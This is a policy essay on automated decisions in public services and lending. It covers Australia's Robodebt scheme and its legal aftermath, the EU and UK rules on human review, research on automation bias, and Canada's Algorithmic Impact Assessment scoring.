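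The designers also treated silence as agreement. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch with the department. Many letters were about benefits from years earlier, and the department sent them to the last address it held or to an online account that the person might no longer check. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Even some people who replied had correctly confirmed their pay for the year with no warning that the system would spread it across fortnights when they had not worked.

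Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had fewer records than the department. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the notices asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department could legally compel employers to provide records, but recipients could only ask. It is reasonable to require people to report their income while they are claiming, but much less reasonable to make them prove it again years later, after telling them they could throw away the evidence.

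### Warnings before and after the launch

In November 2014 a policy official at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the government could not defend the resulting debts in a tribunal. In December a lawyer in the department advised more cautiously that such debts might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Human Services had asked its own lawyers in January 2015 whether it could act automatically when someone failed to respond. Human Services had not asked whether averaging was lawful, so the lawyers' answer did not address it.

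In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop it and work on the necessary legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. The version that ministers approved later that month did not mention averaging, and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A law to authorise Robodebt would have had to alter people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

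Officials also had evidence that averaging gave wrong answers. An internal analysis from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme produced results similar to those of the pilots, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots or testing its screens on users.

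Warnings from staff had little effect. In January 2017, a welfare employee told a journalist that the data matching was producing incorrect debts and that officers could not check the results against evidence people had already provided. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing this, and did not address the incorrect debts. The following month, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an official named Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed.

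The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. Social Services first gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns in it. In April 2017, he reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the available information. Ministers cited his report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

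### How officials defended the scheme

The officials who proposed Robodebt had a real problem. For the 2013–14 financial year, the department found discrepancies for about 260,000 people but had the staff to review only about 30,000. Leaving most people who under-report their income unchecked is unfair to honest recipients and to taxpayers. But the Royal Commission answered that a discrepancy does not necessarily show an overpayment, and that the files that officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. It is also unknown how many of the debts collected were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

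Officials also argued that averaging was the best available evidence, and that the department used it only when people did not provide better evidence when given the chance. This argument has some force when a person reads the letter, understands it and refuses to answer, since an agency cannot wait forever. But many people never saw the letter, and a failure to reply is not evidence of how much someone earned in a particular fortnight. Employers often had better evidence, but the scheme's savings depended on not asking them for it.

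Some staff expected reviews and appeals to correct the errors, and one departmental witness recalled that discussions with the legal division had reached the same conclusion. Yet the debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debts, so people could not easily tell what to dispute. The policy advice of November 2014 had warned that the scheme might discourage appeals.

Successful appeals did not stop the department from using averaging to raise debts against other people. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but ignored its reasoning when handling other debts. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

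### The court cases and the cost

In 2018, a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permitted, but the department never had it finalised. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady fortnightly income. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, that November, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed.

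The federal government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the judge in a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In 2020, the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A 2021 settlement added about $112 million.

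The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen when they settled. These supported a new allegation that officials had known Robodebt was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. The lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for more than $14,000.

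Under the settlement, most people who repaid a false debt can choose between a fixed payment of $1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. People receive nothing if the department calculated their debt from income details they supplied in reply to a notice, even if they spent a long time finding the records.

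Holding individuals responsible has been harder. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four others, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not admit key statements the two had made to its investigators.

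The term "moral crumple zone" fits Robodebt poorly because the department had removed the officer who might have taken the blame for a wrong decision. Recipients bore the cost of the errors first, and taxpayers later paid for the settlements.

### Australian law on automated decisions in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, agencies would have to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit these systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department.

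Australia still has no general law of this kind. Parliament authorises automated decisions one statute at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of legislation that allow them, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who commission new laws that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

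From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act will have a separate duty to be open about automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government asked the Attorney-General in July to lead work on a framework for federal agencies.

In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would go further by requiring agencies to tell people when they have used automation and allowing officials to override a computer's decision. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

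Disclosure alone would have done little to help people whose letters went to old addresses. A right to human review, which European and British rules provide for some decisions, would have helped them only if they knew there was a decision to challenge. The requirement for express authority might have helped more, because officials in 2015 would have had to defend averaging in Parliament. But it would not have protected recipients if Parliament had agreed to let the department treat silence as proof of a debt.

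## European and British rules on human review of automated decisions

European and British law gives people some rights to human review that Australians under Robodebt did not have. Three laws set out when a person must take part in a decision: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They differ on whether software may decide alone, as a hypothetical loan application shows.

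A self-employed plumber applies online for a loan to replace her van. The bank's software gets her score from a credit agency, finds it below the bank's cut-off and rejects her application within seconds. The score is low because the agency has mixed up her file with that of another woman with the same name who stopped repaying her debts.

### The GDPR's ban and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent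 must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The plumber's bank would probably rely on the contract exception. It would have to argue that automation was necessary for the loan, although banks used to lend money without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax this test, so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it.

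The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

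The CJEU was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Under the ruling, the plumber can take her complaint to the agency, which made the mistake. Article 22 still covers the scoring if a bank employee confirms each refusal but almost always follows the score. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender must depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision.

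By default, the GDPR forbids software from making significant decisions alone. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. This matters for people who don't complain, such as the Robodebt recipients whose letters went to old addresses.

The idea behind the ban is older than the GDPR. France restricted purely automated judgements of people's behaviour in 1978. In 1992, explaining an early version of the European rule, the European Commission warned that decision-makers might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abdicate their responsibility. On this view, people are entitled to have somebody consider their case, and an organisation that wants the efficiency of automation has to justify it and be able to show that it complied with the rules. The CJEU gives a more practical explanation, based on risks such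 as error and discrimination. If software became more accurate and less discriminatory than people, only the older explanation would still support the ban.

Enforcement can be slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch one, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed and says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

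### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act regulates the design and use of a system more than the individual decision. By default, it allows high-risk AI systems as long as the companies that make them and the organisations that use them meet certain duties. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope points out. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

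- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. The bank could have an employee monitor the software without anyone looking at the plumber's application. The item on automation bias is particularly weak, because an overseer can know that people rely too much on machines and still do so herself.

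The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both. The second checker adds much less if both struggle with the same blurred image or both trust the machine. EU or national law can drop the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

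Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date could have significantly increased costs. Systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private bank that buys its software in 2027 and never significantly changes it might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

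The AI Act treats the overseer as a safety feature, meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from a faulty product. Article 14 does not give the plumber a right to speak to anyone. The maker and the organisation that uses the system are accountable, and under Article 27 the organisation may also have to assess the effects on people's rights in advance. The postponement was partly a judgement about efficiency, since it saves companies money, but people like the plumber must wait another 16 months for the protection.

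### The UK's move from a ban to safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's ban on significant decisions made solely by software until 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took full effect. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software make most decisions that significantly affect people, but it must tell them about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining ban covers such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or the organisation meets a strict public-interest test.

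Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

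The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed more detailed criteria. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) asks for a reviewer who:

- assesses the decision before it takes effect;
- can influence the outcome;
- has the authority to change it;
- has the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- considers the relevant data.

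Occasional spot checks do not satisfy the draft, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the software doesn't count as human involvement either. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The restriction does not apply to their decisions if the process includes an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an officer who approved every result without reading it would apparently satisfy the test.

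According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the earlier rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and business efficiency while keeping protection against unfairness. The Act relies on people to protect their own interests by complaining. The bank remains accountable for its refusal, but the plumber has to start the review. That may work for her, because she knows that she has always paid her debts, but it works less well for someone who assumes that the computer must be right.

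The table applies the three laws to different ways of refusing her loan.

| How the bank refuses her | GDPR | AI Act, once its duties apply | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses her alone | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed if people can oversee the system effectively | Allowed with safeguards |
| An employee confirms every low score without reading the file | The agency's score is still an automated decision | Doubtful, unless the employee can understand and override the score | Solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
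| An employee studies her file and is free to lend | Article 22 probably does not apply | Consistent with Article 14 | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |

Oddly, the last row means that the plumber has no right under these provisions to contest the bank's decision if a human really made it. She keeps other rights, such as asking for false data to be corrected. But an organisation can avoid duties by claiming that a person makes its decisions, so it matters whether that person's involvement is meaningful.

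Some employers seem not to recognise when their hiring decisions are solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, and found that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted by Chambers). According to Inside Privacy, many had described their tools as merely supporting human decisions. A British job applicant could therefore be denied her right to human review because her employer wrongly believes that a person has already reviewed her application.

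### Do reviewers correct errors?

Each of these laws relies to some extent on people being able to correct a machine's mistakes. Researchers had reasons to doubt that people could do this long before the laws existed. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

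In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use advice from algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm do not reliably help. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame its front-line staff for the results.

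Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone provided the broadest test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 |
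| Person with AI, against whichever does better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 |

A bank could use these results to argue for or against human review, depending on its baseline. If it compared loan officers assisted by software with unassisted ones, it would expect the assisted officers to do better. If its software was already more accurate than the officers, it would expect their review to make decisions less accurate. The experiments predate current AI models, and most did not test a reviewer whose job was to catch rare but serious mistakes, so they are a poor guide to any particular bank. But they weaken the assumption that adding a person improves accuracy.

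Average accuracy can also hide discrimination, which is one of the main reasons lawmakers give for human oversight. In a study published in 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and showed a need for guidance on when to override the system.

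Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People who had no recommendations, or recommendations that favoured no race, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time. Some followed the recommendations even though they considered them poor.

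These two studies used simulated choices, and a real loan officer may know her customers better. But they point to a problem that effort alone can't solve, because discrimination is often a pattern across many cases and a reviewer sees one case at a time. An employee who looks at the plumber's application can't tell that women tend to get lower scores than men with the same income, because finding that out would mean comparing thousands of decisions.

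Reviewers sometimes do catch errors in a single file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused software to show some wrong risk scores. It reported that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's account and could search other records, which gave them information with which to question the score, whereas a loan officer who sees only the plumber's score has no such information.

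The way an organisation sets up the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants sceptical of AI were better at finding errors. Those who had to correct the errors they found, instead of only flagging them, accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank that makes employees write a long justification whenever they override a score, but lets them accept it with one click, may therefore be encouraging them to accept wrong scores.

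Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. None of the three laws goes that far. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

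One objection is that Green's standard is too strict, because unaided officials also make mistakes and nobody asks them for such proof. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with people working alone suggests that an agency might make worse decisions if it abandoned a useful algorithm because it lacked evidence about its reviewers. Small agencies might also struggle to pay for the tests, although the basic one, planting errors in old cases, is cheap. Green's proposal is most convincing when an agency cites human review as its reason for thinking the system is safe.

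### A hearing, reasons and someone to answer

If the bank tested its reviewers and found that they reversed as many correct refusals as wrong ones, accuracy alone would give it no reason to keep paying for them. Defenders of human review would reply that the plumber still has an interest in being heard, in getting reasons for the refusal and in having someone answer for it.

A hearing lets her explain things that the bank did not think to ask about. People also seem to value having a say for its own sake. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), students were given a target for a piece of work. Those who gave their opinion after the target was announced thought the procedure was fairer than those with no say did, even though they could no longer change the target. Those who spoke beforehand thought it was fairer still. The result supports the claim that a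 hearing has value apart from its outcome, but it should also worry anyone designing an appeal process, because an organisation could make people feel fairly treated by giving them hearings that never change a decision.

Giving reasons for a decision depends less on a human reviewer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Software might eventually produce such an explanation better than a busy employee could. The need for reasons is therefore a clearer argument for openness than for having a human decide.

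A person who can answer for a decision is harder to replace with a machine. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. Unlike a scoring model, a loan officer may one day need a loan, and she can feel ashamed of a careless refusal. This argument is strongest for courts, where one citizen decides whether another goes to prison, and weaker for a van loan, which the plumber can seek from another bank.

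In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind. He doubts that human decisions are reliably fairer or easier to explain, and would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Another objection is that a bank that corrects mistakes only on request mostly helps customers with the time and confidence to ask. The others would gain more from better software. But Huq's proposal is compatible with a right to human review, since the bank could test its model for the benefit of all customers and still have a person review the cases of those who say it has their facts wrong.

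The reviewer needs more than permission to intervene. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) describes adequate review as timely, meaningful and competent. The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice impaired participants' judgements more when they saw it before forming their own. The bank's reviewer should therefore read the plumber's account and payment records before seeing the score. The reviewer also needs enough time to do this and a manager who will not penalise reasonable overrides.

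If she has all this, she may notice that the debts are linked to an address where the plumber never lived. She can then approve the loan, explain the mistake and answer for her decision if the plumber later fails to repay. But she also needs a way to get the agency to correct the file, or the next lender will receive the same score.

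## Canada's questionnaire that sets the level of human involvement

Under European and British rules, much depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, whereas Canada's federal government first assesses how much is at stake. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, its staff must fill in a questionnaire about the project. The score puts the project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines whether the software may decide alone or a person must make the final decision.

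The Canadian government calls this questionnaire the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government launched in March 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The secretariat of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and management, maintains both.

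The directive covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies to partial as well as full automation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists the types of system covered, which include software that only matches data, flags unusual cases or recommends an option. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having an official confirm each result, and a Canadian version of Robodebt would have needed an assessment.

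### From answers to an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer has a point value. Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second set of results.

The answers about risk can add up to 169 points. The answers about safeguards earn separate points, up to 77. If a project has at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

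The table combines the current score bands with the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Brief and reversible | Short-term and probably reversible | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Permanent and irreversible |
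| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As level III |
| Outside review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Higher levels also require more personal explanations. At level I, the department only has to publish a general account of how the system reaches common results. At levels III and IV, it must also explain the decision in their own case to each person it refuses.

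The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, after its fourth review. It describes the main changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. In the autumn of 2024, officials had proposed requiring public notice even at level I and approval by a senior official at levels I and II. They also wanted staff to be able to override the software at the lower levels, where it may decide alone, and to keep records of complaints and overrides. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions to 106. According to the 2026 version, outside review and human involvement still increase with the impact level.

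### Scoring a payment for carers

Suppose a department wants software to decide who gets a monthly payment for looking after a sick relative. The software compares the application with tax records and a doctor's certificate, then grants or refuses the payment. The maximum scores in the table are official, but the scores for the carers' payment are hypothetical.

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Carers' payment |
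|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, who the clients are, legal authority | 22 | 13 |
| System | What the software does and who built it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its results | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long they last | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, security and bias | 55 | 28 |
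| Total | | 169 | 88 |

The department also earns 60 of the 77 points for safeguards:

1. 60 ÷ 77 = 77.9%. This is below 80%, so the tool makes no deduction.
2. 88 ÷ 169 = 52.1%. This puts the project at level III, and an official must make every final decision.

Now suppose the department improves its audit trail, which records how the software reached each result, and earns two more points for safeguards:

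1. 62 ÷ 77 = 80.5%. The tool now deducts 15% from the risk score, which falls from 88 to 74.8.
2. 74.8 ÷ 169 = 44.3%. This puts the project at level II, and the software may refuse carers without an official.

The audit trail would help someone investigate a wrong refusal, but it would not make the refusal any less harmful to the carer. The directive would also no longer require the official who might have prevented the refusal, although the department could choose to keep that official.

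A change in one answer about risk could have the same effect. Suppose staff first describe a wrong refusal as hard to reverse, then decide it is easy to reverse because a carer who wins an appeal gets the missing payments. If the new answer scores four points less, the total falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the project drops to level II even without the deduction.

### The judgements in the points

Whether a refusal is reversible depends on whose point of view the staff take. A late payment corrects the mistake for the department, but it may not for the carer if she missed four months' rent and lost her flat. Likewise, the Robodebt refunds could not undo the years people had spent worrying.

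The total also adds together different kinds of harm. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Treasury Board officials chose the points by judging how significant each question was relative to the others. They gave extra points for the use of personal data, for example. As a result, the data questions are worth slightly more than the questions about how the decision affects people's lives.

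Under this scoring, no degree of harm is enough by itself to require a human decision. A system with every available point for impact and none in any other area would score 31%, which is level II. If it also had every point for the project and the kind of decision, it would score 49%, which is still level II. No real system would have such uneven scores, because software that can do people serious harm nearly always uses personal data.

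The government could instead assign a project to level III whenever the project could cause someone serious and irreversible harm, whatever the answers to the other questions. This would treat protection from such harm as a constraint, like the care home resident's right not to be recorded. But almost any decision about income could seriously harm someone, so the government would have to say how likely the harm must be.

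The 15% deduction also reflects a judgement that good safeguards can make up for high stakes. It gives departments more reason to build safeguards, but those safeguards don't have to address the harm that produced the score. A department could earn the deduction mainly through strong privacy protection, then let its software refuse carers who had never complained about privacy. It could also score zero for consultation, since the other safeguards are worth 67 points and the deduction requires only 62.

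Staff who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a protection it isn't sure it has. It is incautious for questions about risk, because a project whose staff haven't found out how the software treats applicants with unusual working hours may score lower than one whose staff checked and found a problem. In the carers' example, a score four points lower because staff didn't know the answers would be enough to remove the official.

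The directive assumes that a human decision becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, but the questionnaire's score doesn't measure whether the official would catch the software's mistakes.

A defender of the points system could accept most of this and still prefer a public rule to letting each department decide in private how much human involvement it could afford. Outsiders can challenge a public rule, as they could the care home's cost ratio.

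### The department assesses itself

The department that wants the software also answers the questions, and even honest officials may see their own project favourably. Robodebt is a warning, because the Canadian questionnaire asks whether a project needs new legal authority, and Australian officials had told their Cabinet that theirs did not.

An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* stored the answers only on the user's computer, where the rest of the government could not see them. Staff could therefore have tried different answers until the level fell, without leaving a public record. The final results are public, so outsiders can question them, but they would need to know a lot about the project to notice a wrong answer.

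Outside reviewers offer better protection. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists testing data for bias and studying the social effects of policies as examples of relevant experience. Under the 2024 proposals, reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the software. But under the 2023 text, a level I project needs no reviewer, so a department that scores its project too low may also avoid the person most likely to notice the mistake.

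Even a careful department may not know what standard to meet. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for one but nobody had developed it, according to openparliament.ca. For example, the directive requires a department to test for unintended bias before launch but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

The directive is also weaker than a law. In *Directive*, Mabkhout uses it as an example of an instrument that guides officials' discretion but is not truly legally binding. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores it, but a carer whose application the software rejected would find it harder to enforce the directive herself.

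### Whether a score has stopped a project

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the national police among the federal bodies that have used the tool to assess their systems. There is much less public evidence that an assessment has led a department to change its plans.

In a published assessment, Canada's immigration department rated software that sorts visitor visa applications at level II. The software could find straightforward applicants eligible, but it could not refuse anyone, and officers made the final decisions. This is a sensible way to divide the work if a wrong refusal is worse for the applicant than a delay. The score is unlikely to be the reason for this arrangement, because level II does not require it and the department had begun testing the software in 2018, before the directive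 existed.

It is also unclear how many federal tools the questionnaire covers. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published the TAG Register, a list of about 300 automated tools in the federal government. At the time, the government had published fewer than thirty assessments, so the public could check the assessments of only a small share of the tools. This does not show that departments broke the rules, because the directive exempts older systems and tools that play no part in administrative decisions.

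Published assessments are also unlikely to include abandoned projects. A department has to publish its results before launch, so if it drops a project after a bad first score, it may never publish anything. The tool might have stopped several projects that nobody outside the government knows about.

No score rules out a system, however. Even at level IV, a department can go ahead if it meets the requirements and the Treasury Board approves. In 2024 officials proposed a separate list of things the government should not do with AI, such as taking police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a list can prohibit a use that the scoring system would only subject to more requirements.

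### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a written assessment instead of a score. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must complete it before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other postponed rules. A European version of the carers' payment would probably fall under it, since the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits.

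The organisation has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- which specific harms each group may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

For the carers' payment, staff would have to write down who might lose out. They might realise that the software would refuse people who look after two relatives part-time, because neither relative's certificate shows enough hours of care. The written assessment would identify these people and the department would have to say what it will do for them, whereas in the Canadian questionnaire the problem would only add a few points for impact to the total.

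The disadvantage is that the staff's answers have no automatic consequences for how the software is used. Article 27 requires them to notify the authority that supervises the market for AI systems, but it sets no threshold above which a person must decide. A department could describe the problem with the two certificates accurately and launch the software anyway. Vague answers are also easy to write, and written descriptions from different departments are harder to compare than scores.

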